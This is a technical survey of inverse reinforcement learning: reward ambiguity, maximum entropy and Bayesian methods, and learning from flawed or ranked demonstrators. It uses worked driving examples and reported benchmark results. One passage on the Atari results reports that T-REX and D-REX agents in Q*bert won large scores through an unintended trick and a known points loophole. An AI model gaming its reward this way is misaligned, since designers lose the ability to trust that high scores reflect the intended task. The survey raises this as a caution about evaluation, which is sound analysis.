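# Inverse reinforcement learning with incomplete demonstrations, incomplete models and multiple expert intentions

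## The standard problem and its four assumptions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. The agent, here called the demonstrator, may be a person, an animal or a machine. The answer is a reward function, which gives each situation and action a number for how much the demonstrator wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reverse problem, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem under its present name in 1998. Control theorists had worked on essentially the same question since 1964 under the name of inverse optimal control, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

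Sometimes the reward itself is of interest, as when a biologist wants to know which trade-offs a foraging animal makes. More often, an engineer wants a machine to do the task. Copying the demonstrator's actions would be simpler, but copied actions may be useless once the surroundings change, whereas a machine can use a reward to plan new actions. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is route recommendation in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

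### Markov decision processes

Nearly all of this work models the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions it can take, and a transition model P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a reward to each pair of state and action. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29.

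A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value V(s) is the discounted total of reward that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same total when the agent first takes a and only then follows the policy, so that

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over next states s′.

An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state and always picks an action that maximizes the optimal action value Q⋆(s, a).

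One more quantity recurs throughout the subject. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and action, scaled so that the frequencies add up to one:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summing over time steps t.

A policy's expected total discounted reward is the sum of each reward times its occupancy, divided by 1 − γ. Suppose a driver at a fork can take a scenic road with reward 1 or a dull road with reward 0. Each road ends in its own car park, where the driver stays forever and receives a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, the policy "take the scenic road" has occupancy 0.1 on that choice and 0.9 on staying in the car park. Its total is 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1, which matches the reward of 1 the driver receives at the fork and 0 afterwards.

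### The inverse problem and its surplus of answers

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its standard form. The learner (the inference algorithm) receives every part of the decision process except the reward. It also receives either the demonstrator's whole policy or, more realistically, a finite set of trajectories, each a recorded sequence of states and actions. It must return a reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal.

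For rewards that depend on the state alone, the condition is short to derive, and Oh sets out the steps in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A policy is optimal if its action in each state has the highest action value. The immediate reward r(s) is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out of the comparison, and what remains is

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and action a.

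For a fixed policy, V is linear in the rewards. The requirement is therefore a set of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, and any reward that satisfies them all is a solution.

Many reward functions make the observed policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every policy then earns the same return, so no data can rule it out. Ng and Russell used a linear program to choose, among the rewards that fit, one that gives the observed policy the widest margin over the alternatives. This excludes the all-zero reward, but it is a heuristic, and the demonstrator's own reward is not guaranteed to have the widest margin.

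Reward ambiguity, the fact that many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well, also has a less obvious source. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and define a new reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

Along any trajectory the added terms cancel, because each step subtracts for leaving a state what the previous step added for arriving there. Only −h of the starting state remains, so every policy's total from that start shifts by the same amount and the policies keep their ranking. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, apart from rescaling by a positive constant, it is the only transformation guaranteed to do so when nothing more is known about the decision process.

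In the fork example, let h be 10 in the dull road's car park and 0 everywhere else. Taking the dull road then gives a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, but each step in its car park gives −1, and these penalties add up to −9 after discounting. The dull road is still worth 0 in total and the scenic road 1. Suppose that roadworks then divert the dull road to the scenic road's car park. Under the original reward, the scenic road is still the better choice. Under the shaped reward, the dull road gives 9 with no later penalty, so a planner would take it. Rawat and Rust stress that rewards that lead to exactly the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different behaviour in another, which is a serious problem when the reward was learned for transfer to new surroundings.

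It also makes an inferred reward hard to evaluate, because comparing it number by number with the true reward would penalise harmless differences. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead recommend finding the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward and measuring how much lower its value is than that of the demonstrator's policy, with both valued under the true reward. This works only in experiments where the researcher chose the true reward and so knows it.

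### Maximum entropy IRL

Three families of methods deal with the ambiguity, and most later work modifies one of them. The most widely used starts from features, which are measured properties of states and actions, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where φ lists the features and θ the unknown weights. A policy's feature expectations are the average discounted totals of the features when an agent follows that policy. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used this fact in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to design an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the demonstrator, even though it may never recover the demonstrator's reward.

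However, many policies can match the same feature expectations. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses the most random distribution over behaviour that still matches them, because any less random distribution would favour some behaviours without evidence from the data. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so paths with equal reward are equally likely.

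Chance in the environment needs some care. The entropy of a whole trajectory includes the randomness of the transitions, so that maximising it would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the fix, which is to count only the randomness of the agent's own choices given what it knew at the time (its causal entropy). The solution is a softmax policy together with a softened form of the usual value equations:

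V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over actions a

Q(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

These are the soft Bellman equations. They differ from those of ordinary planning only in replacing the maximum over actions with a log-sum-exp, a smooth approximation of the maximum.

A demonstrator who chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational. In the general form, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where β is a rationality parameter. If two actions have values 2 and 1, the better action has probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%, at β = 1 and e⁶ / (e⁶ + e³), or 95%, at β = 3. At β = 0 both actions are equally likely, and as β grows the demonstrator approaches optimality. The probabilities depend only on β times the gap between the values, so a careful person with a slight preference between the actions and a careless person with a strong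 one can produce identical data.

The weights θ are fitted iteratively, starting from a guess. Each iteration solves the soft Bellman equations, computes the feature expectations of the resulting policy, and moves θ in the direction of the demonstrator's feature expectations minus the policy's. For example, suppose drivers at the fork take the scenic road 73 times in 100, and the single feature is 1 for the scenic road and 0 otherwise. With θ = 0 the model predicts 50%, so the difference is +0.23 and θ increases. It settles at θ = 1, where the prediction matches the data. The same procedure also maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer note that, under this interpretation, a neural network can replace the weighted sum.

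Ziebart and colleagues tested the maximum entropy model on twelve weeks of GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. On trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's route, against 72% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. A third model, which applies the Boltzmann rule to the optimal action values Q⋆ at each junction, reached 77%. The gain over this junction-by-junction model is small but statistically significant. The two models also assign different probabilities to routes. If three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share their first turn, the junction-by-junction model gives the lone route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, while the maximum entropy model gives each a third.

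### The same model in economics

Econometricians had already derived the softmax formula in a different way. In dynamic discrete choice, which John Rust developed in 1987 from Daniel McFadden's work on one-off choices, the agent sees a reward r(s, a) plus a private shock for each action, and always picks the action that is best for it. The observer sees the state but not the shocks, so the choices look random. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the choice probabilities are exactly the softmax above.

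Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models give the same probability to every possible dataset of states and actions. If an expert chooses an action 73% of the time, the other 27% of choices may be errors, or the expert may never err and have good reasons for them that the observer can't see. No amount of such data can distinguish these explanations, but a machine that takes over the task needs to know which is true, because it should avoid those choices if they are errors and respect the reasons for them otherwise.

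The softmax model narrows the ambiguity because its action frequencies show how much better one action is than another, whereas an optimal policy shows only which is best. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows, as econometricians had earlier, that two rewards produce the same softmax policy only if they differ by a potential, which leaves one free number per state. Economists usually remove this freedom by fixing the reward of one action in each state in advance, for instance at zero for doing nothing. Rawat and Rust call this assumption far from innocuous, since a wrong value still fits past behaviour perfectly but may spoil predictions about a changed environment.

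### Bayesian IRL

The second family declines to pick a single reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a prior, a probability for each possible reward before any data, and treat every observed action as evidence. Their likelihood is the Boltzmann rule applied to Q⋆, and Bayes' theorem then gives a posterior:

P(r | data) ∝ P(r) × Π exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q⋆(s, a′)),

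where the product runs over the recorded pairs of state and action, and the sum over the actions a′ open to the demonstrator in each state. Suppose only two rewards are possible. Under the first, actions A and B have values 2 and 1; under the second, 1 and 2. With even odds to begin with and β = 1, seeing the demonstrator choose A once raises the first reward to 73%, and seeing A three times running raises it to 95%. With β = 3 a single choice of A is enough for 95%. The assumed skill of the demonstrator sets how fast the learner becomes confident, and an assumption that is too generous makes it confident too soon.

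With realistic numbers of states, nobody can write down the posterior, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it. Their algorithm takes a random walk over reward functions. At each step it proposes a small change, checks whether the current best policy is still best, repairs the policy if not, and accepts the change with a probability that depends on how well the new reward explains the data. Averaging the samples helps choose a policy, because the policy that is optimal for the posterior's average reward minimises the expected loss over the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using demonstrators who had stopped learning a little early or planned slightly less far ahead than the task ran. Its estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's method.

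Bayesian IRL takes a lot of computation because, in principle, every proposed reward poses a new planning problem. For years this confined it to small problems. Bajgar and colleagues avoid the repeated planning by modelling uncertainty over the optimal action values instead. They can then compute the reward from those values in one step, without planning, as r(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) minus the discounted expected value of the next state. Theirs is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels, which they demonstrated on two Atari games.

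### The feasible reward set

The third approach is to report the feasible reward set, which consists of all rewards consistent with the demonstrations under the stated assumptions. For an optimal demonstrator, these are all the rewards that satisfy the optimality inequalities. *Offline Inverse RL*, by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, credits this approach to 2021 work by Metelli and colleagues and describes its purpose as postponing the choice of a single reward.

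At the fork, let x be the reward of the scenic road and y that of the dull one, with the reward of both car parks fixed at zero. If an optimal driver takes the scenic road, the learner can infer only that x ≥ y, so the pairs (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−3, −50) are all feasible. If the driver is instead Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and takes the scenic road 73% of the time, then x − y must equal 1, and the feasible set shrinks from a half-plane to a line. Stricter assumptions about the driver give a smaller set, but if they are too strict, it may not contain the true reward. Loosening them makes the set more likely to contain the true reward but also less informative.

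### Expectation-maximization

Many extensions of these three families need to fit a reward when something relevant is hidden, such as a missing stretch of a trajectory or the goal behind it. They usually do this with expectation-maximization (EM). Let x stand for the data, z for the hidden quantity and θ for the parameters. Either z or θ would be easy to estimate if the other were known, so EM alternates between two steps. The expectation step computes the probability of each possible z given the data and the current θ. The maximization step picks the θ that maximises the average of log P(x, z | θ) under those probabilities. Suppose two kinds of trip are equally common, and a given trip has probability 0.08 under the first kind's reward and 0.02 under the second's. The expectation step assigns the trip 80% to the first kind and 20% to the second, and the maximization step refits each reward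 with the trip counted at those weights. Repeating the steps never lowers the likelihood of the data, but EM may converge to a solution that is only locally optimal, so users commonly run it from several starting points.

### The four assumptions

All of the above rests on conditions that real records of behaviour seldom meet.

The standard problem assumes an *optimal demonstrator*, which in every state takes an action that maximises Q⋆(s, a) for its own reward. Maximum entropy and Bayesian IRL assume only that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, with a rationality parameter that the learner knows and that is the same in every state. If a visitor misses the turning to her hotel because one particular junction confuses her, and then circles the block, she violates both assumptions. A learner that assumes she is optimal must infer that her reward favours circling the block.

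*Complete demonstrations.* The dataset contains the true state and the true action at every step of every trajectory, and the recorded state includes everything the demonstrator used to choose the action. Arora and Doshi include perfect observation in their definition of IRL. The assumption fails if, for example, a phone recording a drive loses its satellite signal in a tunnel, because the record then has a gap where the driver could still see the road.

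Under the *complete model* assumption, the learner knows the states, actions, discount factor and transition model, and its features can express the demonstrator's reward. The demonstrator plans with the same transition model, so its beliefs about the world are true. Suppose instead that a hiker walks an hour out of his way because he thinks a bridge is closed, when it reopened yesterday. To a learner that assumes he knows the bridge is open, he seems to enjoy the detour. Behaviour alone can distinguish an unusual preference from a false belief only to a limited extent.

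*Single objective.* One fixed reward function underlies every trajectory from beginning to end. Kang's formal set-up, for example, draws all the data from a single expert policy. This assumption fails for a family that shares a car. If one parent always takes the scenic road at the fork, the other always takes the dull one, and each drives half the trips, a single softmax reward fitted to the car's log gives the two roads equal reward (x = y), even though neither parent is indifferent between them.

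## Demonstrators who make mistakes: noise models, skill estimates and rankings

People violate the optimality assumption in several ways, which call for different remedies. Suppose every driver at the fork prefers the scenic road. A driver who occasionally takes the dull road by mistake makes a *random error*. The better action is still more likely, so these mistakes remain a minority over many trips. If a commuter makes this mistake on 5% of trips and a visitor on 40%, they share a goal but differ in *skill*, and the commuter's trips are better evidence of the goal. An error is *systematic* if it pushes behaviour in one direction. If the scenic turn is so poorly signed that 60% of drivers miss it, most take the worse road, and recording more trips only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

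### How mistakes turn into preferences

At the badly signed turn, a learner that assumes optimality must infer that the two roads are equally good (x = y), since an optimal driver would not otherwise take both. The softmax model does worse, because it fits x − y = log(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41, which would mean that drivers prefer the dull road. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a general tendency of maximum likelihood to assign more reward to whatever demonstrators do often, even where that is not optimal.

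Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, show the effect in a simulated grid where each trip ends in one of three corners. Their flawed demonstrators reached one corner more often than the true reward warranted, so maximum entropy IRL overvalued that corner. They also prove that the policy fitted by maximum entropy IRL earns exactly the demonstrators' average reward, because it matches their feature expectations.

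A planner that maximizes the fitted reward without the noise can do better than that average, but only if the errors were random. If 73% of drivers take the scenic road, the planner takes it every time. At the badly signed turn, though, it takes the dull road every time and does worse than the drivers it learned from.

### The Boltzmann model and its missing scale

The usual model of random error is the Boltzmann rule. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it from the idea of satisficing, or settling for what is good enough. The derivation assumes that a person accepts an expected reward that falls short of the best by some fixed amount. The Boltzmann rule is the most random pattern of choice with that shortfall. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

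Since only β times the gap between two values matters, the rule leaves the scale of the reward open. Q⋆ is a discounted sum of rewards under the best policy, so halving every reward halves every Q⋆ and leaves the best policy as it was. If β doubles at the same time, then

exp(2β × ½Q⋆(s, a)) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)),

and every choice probability stays the same. A driver with x − y = 2 and β = 1 takes the scenic road 88% of the time, and so does one with x − y = 1 and β = 2. The soft Bellman equations have the same property.

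This does no harm for many purposes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes how it ranks policies, so a learner that sees the whole policy but assumes the wrong β still recovers the right ranking. They find that IRL is much less robust to other errors in the model of behaviour, where a very mild mistake can lead to a very large error in the reward.

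The value of β does matter when data are scarce and the candidate rewards have a fixed scale. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested this in small gridworlds with 1,000 candidate rewards. One learner always assumed β = 1. Another first estimated β in a calibration phase by watching the simulated demonstrator pursue a reward the learner already knew. With very erratic demonstrators, the calibrated learner did much better than the first and nearly matched a learner that knew the true β.

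Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. If two actions have true values 2 and 1, the true reward gives the worse action a probability of 27% with β = 1 but only 0.7% with β = 5. With the higher β, a single mistake by the demonstrator therefore nearly rules out the true reward. An estimate that is too low only makes the learner slower to settle on a reward.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β reduced the harm from short-sightedness and from a fixation on the most intense moment of an experience, though often far less than knowing the bias would have. It did not help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Their choices are not a noisier version of the right ones, so no single β can describe them. A single β also fails to fit a person who attends to some features of a task and neglects others. *Robots That Know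 What to Ask* (2026) therefore gives each feature its own rationality value. Its method requests more demonstrations that attend to the neglected features, and raises the values for those features when interpreting the new data.

### Estimating skill and reward together

Calibration requires asking people to pursue a prescribed reward, which is impossible with old recordings. But if several demonstrators share a goal, differences in their behavior can reveal their relative skill. Suppose one driver takes the scenic road 88% of the time and another 73%. Their log-odds are about 2 and 1, so if both want the same thing to the same degree, the first driver's β is about twice the second's. The overall scale of β remains unknown.

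Beliaev and Pedarsani build on this in a method called IRLEED, which they first released in 2024. Each demonstrator i has a precision βᵢ and a bias εᵢ. The demonstrator acts on the reward weights θ + εᵢ instead of the true weights θ, so that

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)),

where Qᵢ is the soft action value under θ + εᵢ. The learner maximises the likelihood of all the data over θ and every βᵢ and εᵢ. Let Fᵢ be the demonstrator's observed feature expectations and F̂ᵢ those of the modelled policy. The gradients are

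for θ: Σ βᵢ (Fᵢ − F̂ᵢ), summing over demonstrators

for εᵢ: βᵢ (Fᵢ − F̂ᵢ)

for βᵢ: (θ + εᵢ) · (Fᵢ − F̂ᵢ).

The update for θ is the same as in maximum entropy IRL, except that precise demonstrators are weighted more heavily. The precision βᵢ falls whenever the modelled policy scores higher than the demonstrator did under the reward estimated for that demonstrator.

The data constrain only the products βᵢ(θ + εᵢ), so the solution is not unique. The two drivers could have θ = 1, no bias, and precisions of 2 and 1, or they could both have a precision of 1, with biases of +0.5 and −0.5 around θ = 1.5. Even θ = 0 would fit, with each driver's whole preference in the bias term. The practical version of IRLEED penalises large biases, which favours the first solution and so assumes that the demonstrators want the same thing. The penalty also leads IRLEED to treat a mistake that everyone makes as part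 of the shared goal. If all drivers miss the badly signed turn equally often, for example, θ = −0.41 with no bias fits the data perfectly.

In the gridworld, Beliaev and Pedarsani tested 121 combinations of precision and bias, with five demonstrators and 40 trajectories from each. IRLEED's policies outperformed those of maximum entropy IRL by 30.3% on average. These demonstrators came from the same model that IRLEED fits, so the result shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold. A test on the Atari game Space Invaders, which added recordings of human players to data from a trained agent, is more informative. IRLEED's score rose from 768 to 910 with the human data, while inverse soft-Q learning, a standard IRL method, stayed at about 755. In simpler control tasks, the two methods performed about equally on clean data from good demonstrators. Outside the gridworld, Beliaev and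 Pedarsani measured only how well the learned policies performed, not whether the rewards were right.

A newer method scores both demonstrators and individual actions. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat each demonstrator's data as a mixture of the same two policies, one good and one bad, in proportions that vary by demonstrator. They train a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced a given state and action. Actions typical of skilled demonstrators are probably good, so the researchers convert the classifier's predictions into a score for each action and use it as the reward. The method alternates between updating the skill estimates and the action scores, using each to improve the other, much as in EM.

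With six demonstrators whose share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%, the method scored 6,085 on a simulated four-legged robot. The best competing method that used the same mixed data scored 1,744. When all six had between 5% and 15% good actions, only 43% to 79% of the actions the method initially labelled good were actually good, depending on the task. Further training in the simulator raised this to between 88% and 99.9%. Here too, the data exactly followed the mixture the method assumes.

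The method also cannot determine from the demonstrations which of its two policies is the good one, because swapping the labels "good" and "bad" throughout fits the data equally well. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check a handful of actions, and a single check works about as well as five.

### Learning from ranked trajectories

Rankings provide more of this outside information. A person who cannot perform a task well can often still tell a better attempt from a worse one. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, comparisons between two trajectories were more informative than demonstrations when the person was very erratic, and less so when the person was highly rational.

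Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned rankings into a reward with an algorithm called T-REX. Let R(τ) be the sum of the learned rewards along trajectory τ. T-REX applies the Boltzmann rule, with β = 1, to a choice between two trajectories:

P(τⱼ preferred to τᵢ) = exp R(τⱼ) / (exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ)).

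The likelihood of all the rankings is the product of these probabilities. Taking the negative logarithm, and dividing top and bottom by exp R(τⱼ), gives the loss

L = Σ log(1 + exp(R(τᵢ) − R(τⱼ))), summing over pairs in which τⱼ ranks higher.

The loss for a pair of trajectories is 0.31 if the learned reward is higher by 1 for the better trajectory, 0.69 if it is the same for both, and 1.31 if it is higher by 1 for the worse one. The all-zero reward ties every pair, so its loss is higher than that of any reward that ranks every pair correctly. Fitting the reward requires no planning, no transition model and no record of the demonstrator's actions.

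Suppose a driver ranks three trips with 2, 5 and 8 minutes of scenic road, preferring the more scenic ones. Matching feature expectations would reproduce the average of 5 minutes. A positive reward per scenic minute explains the ranking, and a planner that maximises this reward will choose a route with 20 scenic minutes if there is one. T-REX can surpass its demonstrations in this way, but the three trips provide no evidence that the driver would prefer more than 8 scenic minutes.

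For their main tests, Brown and colleagues took 12 recordings per Atari game from an agent at successive stages of training and ranked them by true score. T-REX learned a reward from pairs of short clips, 6,000 in most games, without access to the score. A reinforcement learning agent trained on that reward for 50 million frames then beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. In simulated robot tests, a two-legged runner trained with T-REX covered 46.9 units of distance, while the best of its nine poor demonstrations covered 12.5. A four-legged robot covered only 7.3 units, compared with 54.6 in its best demonstration.

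### Rankings from added noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for a person to rank anything. Their algorithm, D-REX, has four steps:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions.
2. Run the copy at several noise levels, replacing each action by a random one with probability 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 (the levels used for Atari).
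3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more.
4. Fit a reward with the T-REX loss and train a new policy on it.

Features that become less common as noise increases get a positive weight, and those that become more common get a negative one. The method assumes that the copied policy is better than random behaviour and that more noise makes it worse. In the tests, average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, using ten demonstrations for each Atari game and one for each of two simulated robots. The table gives both methods' Atari scores, each from the best of three training runs. The methods used different demonstrations, so their scores are not directly comparable.

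| Game | Best demonstration (T-REX test) | T-REX | Best demonstration (D-REX test) | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

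The largest gains deserve some suspicion, because a high score does not prove that the learner inferred the demonstrator's goal. In Q*bert, the T-REX agent found a repeatable trick for luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration contained, even though the learned reward predicted true scores poorly in that game. The D-REX agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

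### When a learner can surpass its demonstrator

The D-REX paper also gives a condition under which the learner is certain to do better than the average demonstration. Let the learned reward be a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Let e be the largest error of this reward in any state, and m the largest difference between any feature expectation of the learner's policy and that of the truly optimal policy. The learner surpasses the demonstrator if

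demonstrator's suboptimality gap > m + 2e / (1 − γ).

The suboptimality gap is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy. The right-hand side is an upper limit on the learner's gap. Differences in features can lower the learner's reward by at most m, because the weights add up to no more than 1. Errors in the reward can change a policy's estimated discounted total by at most e / (1 − γ), and this amount counts twice because the gap compares the learner's policy with the optimal one. If the demonstrator's gap is larger than this limit, the learner must earn more reward than the demonstrator.

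With m = 0.1, e = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the demonstrator's gap has to exceed 0.3. With γ = 0.99 it has to exceed 2.1, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the horizon lengthens. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is worse. Nobody can check it in practice, since e and the gap depend on the unknown true reward. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner may succeed without meeting it.

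Rankings help by reducing e. A demonstration of the best route does not show how the other routes compare, which a planner needs to know if the best route closes. Each ranked pair adds a linear inequality on the reward weights. Brown and colleagues calculate that if these inequalities were random, each would remove about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven would remove 99%. Real comparisons are not random and overlap much more.

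### What rankings add, and how they fail

T-REX outperformed ordinary imitation methods, but the comparison was unequal because T-REX used rankings of the demonstrations by quality as well as the demonstrations themselves. In the main experiments, these rankings came from the true score. D-REX doesn't need to be given rankings, but it assumes that adding noise makes behaviour worse. This assumption can fail when a demonstrator is stuck in a bad habit, because a random action might break the habit.

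Rankings can also be wrong. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues then paid crowd workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations, with six votes on each pair. The majority agreed with the true score on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. The share of wrong pairs does not by itself predict failure. T-REX scored almost nothing in Enduro, where agreement was lowest, but more than doubled the best demonstration's score in Beam Rider, where agreement was only 63%.

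It matters more whether the mistakes cancel out. If raters consistently prefer the flashier of two trajectories, the learner will learn to reward flashiness, and more comparisons of the same kind won't correct this. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses this problem in human comparisons of language model outputs. It varies β across comparisons so that less trustworthy ones count for less. This helps only to the extent that the learner can tell which comparisons are less trustworthy.

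Ranking demonstrations by the order in which they were produced takes less effort, and it makes sense because people usually improve with practice. When Brown and colleagues ranked the robot demonstrations this way, the results were mostly similar to those with true rankings. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. If the observer knows only that the person's average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero, predicting that the person's latest action is the best one works well in the long run. But no method can guarantee recovery of the reward's actual values, because a person who has settled on the best option no longer reveals how much worse the others are. If the person instead converges to Boltzmann-rational behaviour with a known β, their continuing mistakes reveal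 these differences, and simple action frequencies are enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

Long tasks remain difficult. T-REX scored zero in Hero, and also in Montezuma's Revenge when it learned from human players. *SPLASH!* (2025), which extends D-REX to long tasks, attributes such failures partly to the difficulty of comparing clips from different sections of a long game. Recent papers still use T-REX's loss. *TROFI* (2025) uses it to learn a reward from a ranked subset of a fixed dataset, then labels the rest with that reward. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies the loss to noisy rankings of what business software agents did.

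Kim and colleagues construct cases in which the demonstrators' known shortfalls determine the right reward almost exactly, yet both T-REX-style and maximum entropy estimators remain wrong by a fixed amount. These are worst cases built for a proof, so they do not show how often such failures occur. T-REX also needs demonstrators who can be ranked. Two surgeons who are equally good overall but excel at different operations give it no ranking to learn from, although an upper bound on each surgeon's suboptimality gap would still rule out some rewards.

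## Demonstrators whose errors are bounded

Setting an upper limit on a demonstrator's suboptimality gap requires no model of the errors, so the limit can hold whether they are random or systematic. A hospital may be confident that none of its surgeons falls far short of the best possible results without knowing how their mistakes arise. A reward is then feasible if, under it, each demonstrator's gap is within the limit declared for that demonstrator.

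### Weaker demonstrators alongside an expert

A racing team may have recordings of professionals, test drivers and beginners. Poiani, Curti and colleagues, in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), asked what the weaker drivers add when the learner already sees an optimal expert. In their formulation a feasible reward must make the expert optimal and must also satisfy, in every state s and for every weaker demonstrator i,

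V_expert(s) − Vᵢ(s) ≤ ξᵢ,

where ξᵢ is the declared limit.

At the fork, an expert who takes the scenic road shows that x ≥ y. Suppose that both rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that a weaker driver, whose error is at most 0.5, takes the dull road. Then x − y is at most 0.5. This rules out a quarter of the reward pairs that the expert's choice left open, namely those for which the dull road is worse by more than 0.5.

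More generally, let ζ(s, a) be the amount by which action a is worse than the expert's action in state s. A weaker demonstrator loses ζ(s, a) whenever it takes an action the expert never takes, and its gap is the discounted total of these losses. Each limit ξᵢ on a demonstrator's gap therefore gives linear inequalities on ζ. If both policies are deterministic, no action the weaker demonstrator takes instead of the expert's can be worse by more than ξᵢ. Without the weaker demonstrator, the only upper limit on ζ is 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. A demonstrator who behaves exactly like the expert adds no further constraint on ζ.

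Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller set takes at least as many samples as estimating the expert's set alone, and can take many more if the weaker demonstrators choose some of their actions only rarely.

### Doing without the expert

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert. They require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all pairs of state and action, which fixes the scale of the limits. Demonstrator k has occupancy measure d_k and limit ε_k, and a feasible reward must satisfy

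max Σ r(s, a) d(s, a) − Σ r(s, a) d_k(s, a) ≤ ε_k,

where the maximum runs over the occupancy measures d of all policies. Linear programming duality removes this maximum. The learner introduces an unknown number v(s) for each state and looks for r and v such that

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), for every s and a

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) − Σ r(s, a) d_k(s, a) ≤ ε_k, for every k,

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The first condition forces v to be at least the optimal value in every state, and the optimal value function itself meets it. A suitable v therefore exists exactly when every gap is within its limit. Both conditions are linear in r and v, so a standard solver can handle them. Each demonstrator contributes one inequality of the second kind, and the joint feasible set is the intersection of the demonstrators' separate sets.

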